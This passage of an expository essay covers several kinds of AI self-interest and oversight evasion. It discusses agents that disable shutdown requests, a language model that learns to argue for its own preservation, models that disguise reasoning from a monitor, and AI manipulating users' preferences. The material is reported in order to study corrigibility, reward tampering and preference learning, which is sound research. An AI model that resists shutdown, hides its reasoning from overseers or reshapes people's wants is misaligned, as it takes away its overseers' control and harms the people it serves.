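The last two designs are uninfluenceable. Everitt and colleagues count cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game, as an example of the fourth design. Armstrong shows how to translate between this framework and the one with the parents by treating the user's true preferences as part of the agent's environment.

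Under some assumptions, an agent of the fourth design would interfere with the user's input only to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could also get information by forcefully interrogating the user, even though it can't change the answer.

The design also depends on its model of humans. The usual assumption that people are noisily rational doesn't describe how their input would look after the agent had tampered with it. The counterfactual design avoids this problem when the agent can learn from experience how users update the program, but it has the blind spot for unexpected corrections.

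Even a well-protected reward function can receive false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees. It can do the equivalent of taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. The agent needs accurate beliefs for planning, so it has less reason to corrupt them. But the designers then need a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly.

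### When the learner supplies its own training data

The robots in these grids plan their manipulation, but a language model can influence its own training without any planning, because in the usual method of learning from human feedback, people compare answers that the model wrote. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show how this works with an extreme case. They trained a model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and with a poor answer that didn't mention it the rest of the time.

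They then had another language model, GPT-4.1, rank the answers in place of human raters. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in 0.1% of pairs. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36% and 1%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the word in 77% of such pairs. After further training against this reward model, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

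The goal this model learned depended on which answers it had given the raters to choose from, as well as on their preferences, so the learning process was influenceable. Hahm and colleagues got similar results with more worrying habits, such as promoting a brand or arguing for the model's own preservation, when they used the reward model to pick the best of several answers. However, they had deliberately trained the link between quality and bias into the model. When they made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias did not grow. The experiments show how the effect could arise, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

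### The case for fixing the process and the case against

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running, and that designers who want it to be unriggable or uninfluenceable have to work out much of it rigorously beforehand.

They don't prove the first half, but the reason is easy to see. People decide whether to modify a process after watching what the agent does. Suppose the parents tell the child that they will reconsider its career if it seems unhappy. A child told to become a doctor can then sulk until they suggest banking. The parents' offer makes the process more responsive to the child's welfare, but also easier for the child to manipulate.

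Designers might try to avoid this problem by treating every modification as evidence about a fixed fact, namely what people want. That works only for modifications they foresee, and the drone's designers had not foreseen the engineer's modification.

The argument for fixing the process gets stronger as agents become more capable. A weak agent with a riggable process may never find out that it can affect the answer, but a strong one will look for the goal that is easiest to satisfy and may manipulate the people it is supposed to learn from. Armstrong lists some ordinary ways to do this, such as asking when someone is tired, choosing whom to ask, or phrasing the question to suggest the answer. An agent has no reason to use these tactics if they don't affect the result of its learning process.

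The argument for leaving the process amendable is that designers make mistakes. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives three reasons people may need to change an agent's goal. They may have specified it badly, as when training on user approval made language models flatter people. The agent may have learned a well-specified goal incorrectly. Or people may change their minds, perhaps because of something the agent told them.

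Making the learning process uninfluenceable does not prevent these mistakes. Carey's robot with the sign error could not alter θ, but it still took the action that left the human 50 worse off.

Some experimental evidence bears on a weaker version of the view that the learning process should be amendable. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a language model that learns a reward by learning to distinguish 4,000 examples of good answers from its own. The reward can depend on length, so the model can raise it by changing the length of its answers without improving them. In comparisons with an instruction-tuned model, the model scored 58.1% when the reward was frozen after the first fit and 85.8% when the system kept refitting the reward to the model's latest answers.

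This is a good reason not to freeze a learned reward, but it does not justify letting people rewrite the learning process, because the rule for refitting never changed. The model also could not alter the 4,000 examples, which supplied the human side of the data. The object-level goal could change while the process that produced it stayed fixed, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

### Accepting changes without seeking them

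The dilemma would matter less if an agent could affect a modification but had no reason to. Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes one way to arrange this. Suppose an agent maximises u and its operators may switch it to v. At the switch, it receives a one-off adjustment, so that its new score is

v − E(v | switched) + E(u | not switched)

Suppose the agent expects 8 from u without the switch and 3 from v with it. The adjustment adds 5 if the switch happens, so the agent expects 8 either way. It therefore pursues u fully until the switch and v afterwards, and does nothing to prevent or cause the switch.

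Armstrong points out that this indifference leads the agent to sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. A robot that collects rocks today and will collect diamonds tomorrow would smash the diamonds if they slowed it down slightly. It may also neglect the equipment that will update its goal, or build helpers whose goals can't be updated. An agent that is uncertain about its goal and expects to learn more has a reason to keep the diamonds intact.

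*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a similar principle. It first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so the agent doesn't need to avoid updates in ways that would reduce its reward. It then rewards each action by the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting them.

In the paper's example, an agent heading for a target has to cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down. It can first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1 from that, and a request comes half the time.

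| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 9 | 9 + δ |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one rather than for being shut down. The paper reports that the method works in grids like this one. The method also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down when it was given to them as an instruction in a prompt.

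The method gives the agent no reason to leave updates alone if blocking them has no downside for it. Designers must therefore ensure that interfering with the update channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. They must also decide which channels count, because the agent has a reason to accept updates only from those.

*MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its present step, which includes an overseer's approval of that step. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learner can have an incentive to control all of them. A child trained this way wouldn't choose which parent to ask based on the career that would follow, but it could still try to influence the approval it is about to receive.

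Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn its goal through an uninfluenceable process, so it would plan for several possible goals and have no reason to steer the learning towards an easy one. But it would ignore the possibility that people might change the process, just as Everitt and colleagues' third agent ignores changes to its reward function, so it would not resist the change. If the learning went wrong, users could replace the process with one that outputs whatever reward function they have installed.

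This seems the most promising answer to the dilemma, although Everitt and colleagues describe it in a single paragraph and don't test it. Its weakness is that an agent with no incentive to protect its learning process won't protect it from accidents or intruders either. For agents that use their present reward function, Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to guard that function against accidents or to let the user change it. The same trade-off applies to the learning process. While designers still expect to find serious mistakes in that process, they gain more from being able to change it than from having the agent protect it, provided they guard the update channel themselves.

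## An assistant whose user's preferences change

Even if nobody can tamper with its learning process, an agent will still be misled if the person it is learning about changes. Most assistance games leave this possibility out. In the usual version, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, the human's goal is drawn from a probability distribution at the start and stays the same until the game ends. That does no harm in a game with four blocks, but a person who uses an assistant for ten years will probably come to want different things. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists some ordinary causes, such as growing older, being hungry, or acting on a preference, which can change it.

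### What a small chance of change does

Suppose an assistant orders dinner for someone who prefers either spicy or mild food, and who picks the kind she prefers two times in three. Each spicy choice doubles the odds that she prefers spicy food, and each mild choice halves them. Starting from even odds, twenty spicy choices in a row give odds of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. Then an illness changes her taste, and she picks mild food every evening. The assistant needs twenty of these choices to return to even odds and a twenty-first to favour mild food, so for nearly three weeks it treats her mild choices as exceptions to a preference for spicy food.

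Designers can instead give the assistant a human model in which preferences change. Say that before each dinner there is a 5% chance that she has switched. If p is the assistant's probability that she preferred spicy food yesterday, its probability for today, before it sees her choice, is

q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

and after a spicy choice this rises to 2q/(1 + q). The first step pulls the belief towards one half and the second pushes it up. The two balance when p is about 0.95, so after that, more spicy choices make no difference. When her taste changes, three mild choices lower p to 0.83, 0.66 and then 0.47, and the assistant switches to mild food.

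| Assumed chance of change before each dinner | Confidence after twenty spicy choices | Mild choices needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999999 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 2 |

An assistant that reverses quickly is also more easily misled by chance. Someone who still prefers spicy food has about a 1 in 27 chance of picking mild food on any three given evenings, and the assistant in the third row may then wrongly conclude that the preference has changed. Designers therefore have to estimate how often people's preferences change, or at least supply a prior from which the assistant can learn the rate.

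The ceiling on confidence also affects when the assistant defers. In the off-switch game with equal stakes, the robot stops deferring when its confidence exceeds the reliability of the human's verdict. If this woman answers direct questions correctly 98% of the time, the assistant with the static model stops deferring after six spicy choices. The assistant that allows a 5% chance of change never becomes more than 95% confident by watching her, so it always has a reason to ask, as long as asking is only a small burden. It never finishes learning what she wants today, but it remains certain that she wants one of two things and that she switches at the rate its designers chose.

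### Changed requests and changed preferences

New behaviour doesn't always mean a new preference. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell described a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then hears that her child is in the emergency room. She no longer wants to go to the airport, but she cares about the same things as before. A static model with enough detail would handle this correctly, because her concern for her child was always part of her preferences, but a model like the dinner assistant's would record a change in her preferences.

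*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports on people whose moral preferences shifted over several sessions. Two groups of participants took fewer features of each case into account in the later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been reading less carefully. Sometimes even a researcher with all the data can't tell which. The paper suggests that designers could sometimes disregard such a change, because they want the preferences people have when considering all the information. It leaves open whether an AI should follow the latest preferences, earlier ones or some combination.

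### Three dishes and two plates

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Mark Bedaywi, Michael Jordan, Russell and Nika Haghtalab, presents algorithms that need no estimate of how often people's preferences change. A person and an assistant play many rounds, and the person can have a different preference in each. In every round the person acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward, but not what its other options would have earned.

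Suppose that each evening the user wants soup, curry or salad, and can tell the assistant only by putting out a red or blue plate. The right dish earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Two plates can't distinguish three dishes, so she and the assistant have to give up on one dish. If over 100 evenings she wants soup 50 times, curry 30 and salad 20, they do best by using one plate for soup and the other for curry, which earns 80 points.

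Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success against an arrangement of this kind, chosen with hindsight:

assistance regret = α × (points from the best fixed pair of rules) − (points actually earned)

With α = 1, a pair that earned 65 points would have a regret of 15. Dinner can vary under the benchmark's fixed rules because her rule specifies which plate she puts out for each preference. She can therefore want something different every evening without making the benchmark harder to reach.

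The two players learn separately. Her algorithm uses her past preferences to plan for both players, then carries out her half of the plan. For each plate, the assistant records which dishes have recently earned points. The paper proves that the pair's regret is at most the regret of her plan, plus the assistant's losses while it catches up after each change of plan, plus a small allowance for unlucky runs. The pair does best if she rarely changes the plan and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

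With these algorithms, regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It falls to about a tenth when T becomes 10,000 times larger. The pair can do better if they agree beforehand on a codebook that lets her announce a new plan through a sequence of plates. Regret then grows roughly as √T, and making T 100 times larger cuts the average to about a tenth. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

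These guarantees concern the very long run. The most anyone could lose is one point per evening. For two plates and three dishes, if the unstated constants are 1, the first bound falls below that maximum only after more than 100 million evenings, and the second after about a million. Actual losses could be much smaller than the bounds, and the paper says the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

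Two assumptions seem more restrictive than the slow rate. The assistant has to see the true reward after every round, whereas the robot that helped with slot machines in an earlier section never saw the payouts. The guarantee also covers only a person who follows the online convex optimisation algorithm that the paper specifies for her, and few people make everyday choices that way.

### Where the 63% limit comes from

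The guarantees use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the pair's average score will eventually be at least about 63% of what the best fixed rules would have earned. In the dinner example, this lowers the benchmark from 80 points to 51, so a pair with 65 points has already beaten it.

The figure comes from a well-known puzzle. Suppose she has k plates and many possible moods, and each dinner suits several moods. The assistant can then use at most k different dinners, and the pair wants the k that together suit the most moods. A simple method is to pick the dinner that suits the most moods, then the one that suits the most of those remaining, and so on. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible total. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows.

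The computer scientist Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would also solve a huge family of problems with no known fast solution. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the puzzle can be rewritten as an assistance game. So unless fast randomised algorithms can solve that whole family, no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a better fraction with regret that stays manageable as games get larger.

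This limits what anyone can guarantee for every large game. A computer can try all 72 pairs of rules in the game with three dishes and two plates, but a game with 20 preferences and 10 actions for each player has 10³⁰ pairs, which is too many to try.

### When preferences respond to the assistant

The user's preferences may change in any pattern, but the paper requires the whole sequence to be settled before the first round, so nothing the pair does can affect what she wants later. The appendix explains why this is needed by letting an opponent choose her preference each evening. The opponent has seen every earlier evening and knows how likely each player is to choose each rule, but not which rules they will pick that evening.

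For the pair to get soup right more than half the time, there must be a plate that the assistant answers with soup more than half the time. The same goes for curry and salad. One plate can't have two such dishes, so with two plates, at least one of the three dishes will succeed half the time at most. The opponent makes her want that dish. Over 300 evenings, the pair earns at most 150 points on average. With hindsight, a fixed arrangement could have given up the dish she wanted least often, which was at most 100 times, and earned at least 200. The regret is at least a sixth of a point per evening, and no amount of learning reduces it. (That is with α = 1. Against the 63% benchmark, the same argument needs at least five dishes and four plates.)

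This is a worst case. A real person's tastes may respond to what she eats without being as hard to satisfy as possible. If she were just tired of last night's dish, for example, the assistant could easily learn her preferences. The proof shows that no guarantee can cover every way preferences could respond, but guarantees may still be possible for particular ways.

Assistance regret can also be misleading when the assistant can affect what people want. Suppose the assistant finds a way to make its user want soup every evening, and then serves soup. It gets the maximum score, and so does the benchmark, because both are scored by the preferences she ended up with. The assistant's regret is therefore zero, even though it changed her tastes to make them easier to satisfy.

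The game allows the user's preferences to change in any sequence, with no prior and no assumed rate of change. But she can only switch among a fixed list of possible preferences. The available actions and the reward each preference assigns to each pair of actions also stay fixed.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues study an AI that can change what people want. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds "cognitive states" that a person can be in, each with its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. A cognitive state includes beliefs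 and moods as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning rewards don't separate them.

Any action can now receive a score from every one of these reward functions, including those the person doesn't hold at the time. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob gives −100 to a day on which the AI shows him such material and 10 to a day on which it doesn't. If he sees it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and then gives 100 to seeing more and −100 to seeing none. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. These are the totals for ten days:

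| Whose preferences score the ten days | Always show him the material | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's daily satisfaction will convert him if the plan lasts at least three days, because the later gains then outweigh the loss of 100 on the first day. If only his final judgement counts, the AI will convert him even when the plan lasts a single day.

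Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but only because he starts out disliking the material. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him that way, and convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A person's original preferences can also give an AI a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. To serve this ambition, an AI motivates him to become one, but he hates it. By his original preferences, the AI should keep him writing.

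### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. In the table, Bob starts with his original preferences.

| Rule | What scores the AI's actions | What the AI does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His preferences at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | His preferences at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
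| Initial | His preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks preferences in, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | The preferences he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | His preferences at each moment, but the AI must not affect how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
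| Myopic | His present preferences, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

The natural-shifts rule resembles the default policies of the previous section. The myopic rule fails with clickbait because a misleading headline gets an immediate click, and the reader loses trust only later. Planning further ahead removes the reason to use clickbait but gives the AI time to benefit from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing how far ahead the AI plans can't remove every incentive for it to influence people.

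Their own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Of these plans, it requires one that can't be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. This permits influence that every possible version of Bob would welcome. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy material, so in his case the only acceptable plan is to do nothing.

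Among the rules compared, those that let the AI do much for people also let it change them in ways they may not want, while those that reliably prevent this often stop the AI from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the more permissive rules, though they note that the resemblances depend on simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the real-time rule, and training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the final rule, which would help explain why such models flatter their users.

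The examples are tiny and use made-up numbers. They prove that every rule can go wrong, but they don't show how often each would do so with real people.

### Why behaviour can't settle the question

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she gives −100 to being nudged and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised, she gives 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone, even for times when she is tired. The numbers and the effects of the AI's actions are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled at what the other AI did to Bob.

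If they are right about both cases, no rule based only on the numbers can be correct, because it would recommend the same action in each. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, so more observation wouldn't help. In the ties in earlier sections, the agent didn't know what someone wanted. Here it knows what she wants now and what she would want later, but it still has to decide which of these counts.

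One could object that the numbers don't reflect the fact that Bob's change involves false beliefs while Diana's doesn't. A richer model could include this difference, or could let people score the change itself as well as the days before and after it. This seems a promising way to separate the two cases, but the designers would have to decide that deception matters and how much. They could ask people, but the answer would depend on when they asked. For example, after Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he is glad that the AI showed him what he believes is the truth.

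A defender of the real-time rule might instead say that the scores are wrong. If the original Bob really hated the thought of spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first day far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his again, with no natural place to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, an assumption philosophers dispute.

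In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell, a co-author of both the 2024 and the 2026 papers, describes the "plasticity of human preferences" as an open problem of great importance. The philosophical part is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and here he refers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. The practical part is ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He thinks social media algorithms already do something similar when they make users' clicks more predictable. His first principle doesn't specify whether a machine should satisfy past, present or future preferences.

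The designers will usually have to specify the rule for weighing the person's earlier preferences against her later ones. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designers have chosen such a rule, or any other way of scoring whole histories, the problem turns back into an ordinary one with a single unchanging reward function. The assistant will still respond as the person's preferences change, but the rule for weighing them is part of its fixed meta-goal.

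Users could make some of this choice themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for fast food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. The assistant could have asked her at the start what to do if this happened, and she might have said to wait a day and then do as she asks. This would respect both her earlier and later preferences fairly well. Asking in advance works here because Alice foresaw that she might change and in which direction. Bob did not foresee his change, and if the assistant asks him about its influence only afterwards, his answer will reflect his new preferences.

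## Agents that would revise their own framework of values

In Bob's case, the assistant's fixed meta-goal included both the rule for weighing his earlier preferences against his later ones and the list of preferences he could come to have. Some philosophers and AI researchers think an agent should be able to revise its meta-goal too. They disagree about whether this is possible and how to keep the revisions from going wrong.

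### Dividing a value into finer ones

In the mildest version, an agent keeps the values it has and learns to draw distinctions within them. For example, a care robot that spends its evenings with an elderly woman values keeping her company at 6 and doing the housework at 5, so it keeps her company. It has never distinguished between talking to her and sitting quietly in the same room. If it thought about the difference, it might conclude that one is much better than the other.

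Standard decision theory cannot represent such a discovery. It starts with fixed options and a fixed value for every outcome, and only the agent's beliefs about the facts can change. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a more flexible framework in the 1960s. It treats acts, facts and outcomes as propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Because "keep her company" can be true in many ways, an agent can divide it into finer propositions indefinitely.

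A recent extension of this framework works out what an agent should expect before it makes such a division. Let A be the act it currently ranks highest, with value U(A). Dividing A produces two finer acts worth u₁ and u₂. If the agent did A without distinguishing them, it would do the first with probability q. It doesn't know these three numbers in advance, but it has a probability distribution over them. The main assumption is

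U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

so the agent's present value for A must equal the value it expects the undivided act to have after reflection. The agent must also give some probability to u₁ and u₂ being different, and q can't be 0 or 1. It follows that

E[value of the best option after the division] > U(A)

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is above it whenever they differ. An agent that can pick the better part therefore expects to do better than one that takes the mixture. The result is a counterpart, for values, of Good's theorem about the value of information.

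Suppose the robot would talk half the time and sit quietly half the time. It thinks there is a 50% chance that both are worth 6, a 25% chance that talking is worth 9 and sitting quietly 3, and a 25% chance of the reverse. The average is 6 in every case, so the main assumption holds. After reflection, the robot's best option is equally likely to be worth 6 or 9, for an expected value of 7.5.

The robot gains only if it can choose between the parts. It could not do so if it divided the evenings into those when she is cheerful and those when she is sad. The theorem also covers only the act that currently ranks highest. If the robot instead divided the housework into parts worth 5.5 and 4.5, it would still keep her company and would gain nothing.

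Reflection takes time, so it can also stop being worthwhile. If each further division adds less than the one before, the best policy is to continue as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the loss from the delay. With successive gains of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2 and a loss of 0.5 each time, the robot should reflect twice, for a net gain of 1.1, and then act on its values as if they were settled.

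### Conflicts that finer distinctions remove

For the woman who could not rank two flats, the new one scored 8 for convenience and 3 for space, and her current one scored 4 and 6. Suppose "move to the new flat" has two versions that nobody had considered. She would probably take it furnished, which leaves little room and scores 2 for space, but there is a 20% chance that she would take it unfurnished, which scores 7. The average space score is still 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. Once she sees the distinction, she can ask for the flat unfurnished, which scores 8 and 7 and beats her current flat on both counts, so she doesn't have to decide how much convenience a given amount of space is worth.

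The extended framework guarantees only that such an option will appear with some probability, provided the agent hasn't already ruled it out. Dividing an option may just as easily produce more choices that she can't compare.

The same idea applies to conflicts between agents. Two people who each want an orange might settle for half each. If they find out that one wants only the peel and the other only the juice, both can get everything they wanted. For a standard model of bargaining, the extension proves that both sides expect to gain from drawing such distinctions whenever they might turn out to weight the parts differently. A similar result holds for competitive games, except those like chess where the players know that one side's gain will always be the other's loss. Some conflicts between an AI and its users could be like the one over the orange, and an agent that treats its goals as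 final would have less reason to look for the distinction that resolves them.

These results are a good reason for an agent to regard its values as provisional, but they have a gap. Suppose the care robot tosses a coin instead of reflecting. On heads it comes to value talking at 9 and sitting quietly at 3, and on tails the reverse. The average is still 6, so all the assumptions hold, and the robot expects to gain 3 points. The woman gains nothing, because the coin has no connection to what is good for her. The theorem measures the gain by the robot's revised values, and its assumptions can hold whether the robot finds out what matters or starts to care about something at random. Armstrong's condition on averages had a similar weakness, since it allowed the chess player to swap its goals. An agent that revises its values needs some further standard for what counts as an improvement.

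### Whether a machine can learn a final goal

Petersen's definition of learning excludes the coin toss. If cosmic rays or a hammer rearranged his brain, he would not call the result learning, even if his thinking improved. Learning requires feedback, which compares how a system is doing with how it should be doing. The program AlphaZero learned from such feedback to value its queen, because chess games tend to go better for a player who keeps it. AlphaZero would still sacrifice the queen to win, so it valued the queen only as a means to winning.

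In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) describes "Hume's dilemma" for a system that changes its final goal. If the system changes the goal because it fell short of some standard, meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Bostrom's sealed envelope avoids the dilemma because the AI changes only its beliefs about the goal.

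Petersen accepts this as a kind of learning, as long as the goal starts out vague. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, begins by hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer. One can say that he acquired a better final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and found a better way to achieve it. Petersen doubts there is a sharp line between the two, because "be happy" gives so little guidance. Some philosophers hold that practical reasoning consists partly in making vague ends more definite. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague, since someone has to decide whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper.

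An agent also needs a way to choose between competing interpretations of its goal. Petersen suggests coherence, the overall fit among everything the agent believes and wants. He compares this to seating guests at a wedding, where some pairs get on better than others and the planner looks for the arrangement that works best overall. Similarly, someone who wants grapes that seem out of reach might find a new way to get them or stop wanting them, depending on what else he believes and wants.

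In 2016 Petersen called coherence too formal to count as a fixed goal, but in 2020 he wrote that one could call maximal coherence the true, final and unlearnable goal of such an agent. The later view seems right, because an agent that revises everything else for the sake of coherence has no reason to revise that goal. The earlier view still has some merit, because coherence rules out very few goals. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent.

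For this reason, the 2020 paper proposes that designers give the machine several simple, fixed rewards and let it work out how to blend them into one complex goal. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's made-up scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks people agonise over such decisions because some combinations really are better for them than others, which would mean that there is something to learn about the weights.

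He also warns of "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, in which an agent comes to want whatever is easy to get, like someone who decides that the grapes out of reach are probably sour. The child who asked the parent most likely to say "banker" did something similar. Coherence alone offers little protection, because an agent that wants only what it can easily get has few conflicts between its beliefs and desires.

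### Understanding a goal differently

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, disputes the common view that a rational agent would never change its final goal. He calls the reasoning behind this view the finality argument. It holds that an agent judges even a change of goal by the goal it already has, which is also Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity.

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous if it works out for itself how to reach a destination, but philosophers usually reserve the word for someone who decides what principles to live by. If the finality argument is right, a rational machine can be autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

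Totschnig considers two objections to the argument and finds both inconclusive. The first is that people do change their ultimate aims, for example when they give up a political cause to devote themselves to their families. Defenders reply that human minds are a muddled product of evolution and never had a single final goal. The second is that it seems absurd that a very intelligent machine would turn the universe into paperclips. Defenders reply that this seems absurd only to humans.

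Totschnig's main objection is that the argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. An agent can only understand its goal in terms of what it knows, so as it learns more, its understanding of the goal will probably change. In an example he takes from Petersen, a paperclip maximiser would have to decide whether something shaped like a paperclip still counts as one when all the paper is gone, along with everyone who might have used it. Its original instructions don't settle this. He argues that an agent's view of whether its goal is valid also depends on its understanding of the world.

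This shows a limit of the finality argument, which concerns an agent that considers replacing its goal on purpose. An agent that comes to understand its goal differently hasn't decided to replace it. Soares's diamond maker, whose new physics no longer contained the atoms that defined "diamond", could not have kept its old understanding even if it had wanted to. Still, a defender of the argument can say that, as with the envelope, only the agent's beliefs have changed. On either description, people might not welcome the new interpretation. Totschnig himself asks how confident people can be that the law such a machine gives itself will include respect for human beings.

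### The case against closed specifications

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) thinks values that can't change are the greater danger. He argues that assistance games, RLHF and Constitutional AI (in which a language model revises its answers according to written principles) all treat human values as a fixed object to optimise for. A robot in an assistance game is uncertain about a person's utility function but assumes she has one. Spizzirri traces the problem to "closure", the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs.

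He distinguishes closure of a system's parameters, its objective, its human oversight, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. By this test, nearly all the agents in the earlier sections are closed. The robot arm that adds new goals to its list comes closest to being open, but its rule for adding them never changes.

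Spizzirri's case rests on three premises. One is Hume's observation that facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Someone who prefers one chatbot answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction or a passing whim, or may have misread the question, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. The observation is correct, so some further premise has to connect the data to values. Assistance games add the premise that the machine should satisfy the person's preferences. Spizzirri objects that this only moves the gap between facts and values elsewhere. But his own alternative would also need a connecting premise, and he accepts that it wouldn't close the gap in the philosophical sense. Hume's point therefore doesn't particularly favor open systems over closed ones.

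Another premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, no single utility function can represent them all. Philosophers dispute Berlin's claim, and Petersen's view of Raiffa's decision seems to conflict with it. If Berlin is right, the original assistance games rest on a false assumption, but the version by Benavoli and colleagues does not, because it lets a person call two options incomparable. Spizzirri replies that such methods only postpone the difficulty, because the machine must eventually act, and must then weight the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He is right that a machine can't ask about everything, but deferring to people where it matters is the purpose of an assistance game, and the example of the unfurnished flat shows that finer distinctions sometimes make weighting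 unnecessary. Berlin's argument is strong against a single reward score but weaker against fixed procedures in general.

The remaining premise is that any static encoding of values will be a poor fit for the world a capable AI creates. Spizzirri imagines an assistant trained to get its user's consent before doing anything important, where "consent" means explicit approval. Over time it builds rapport with people, and they start to approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets their approval, but this no longer shows that they agree freely.

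This is persuasive against a fixed list of rules, but "any static encoding" is too broad. People knew about flattery and manipulated consent long before AI, so designers could have made the distinction in advance. A meta-goal that refers to whatever people want can also follow changes in what they mean by consent. The machine's model of people is more vulnerable, because it may still treat approval as a sign of free agreement after the rapport has made approval unreliable.

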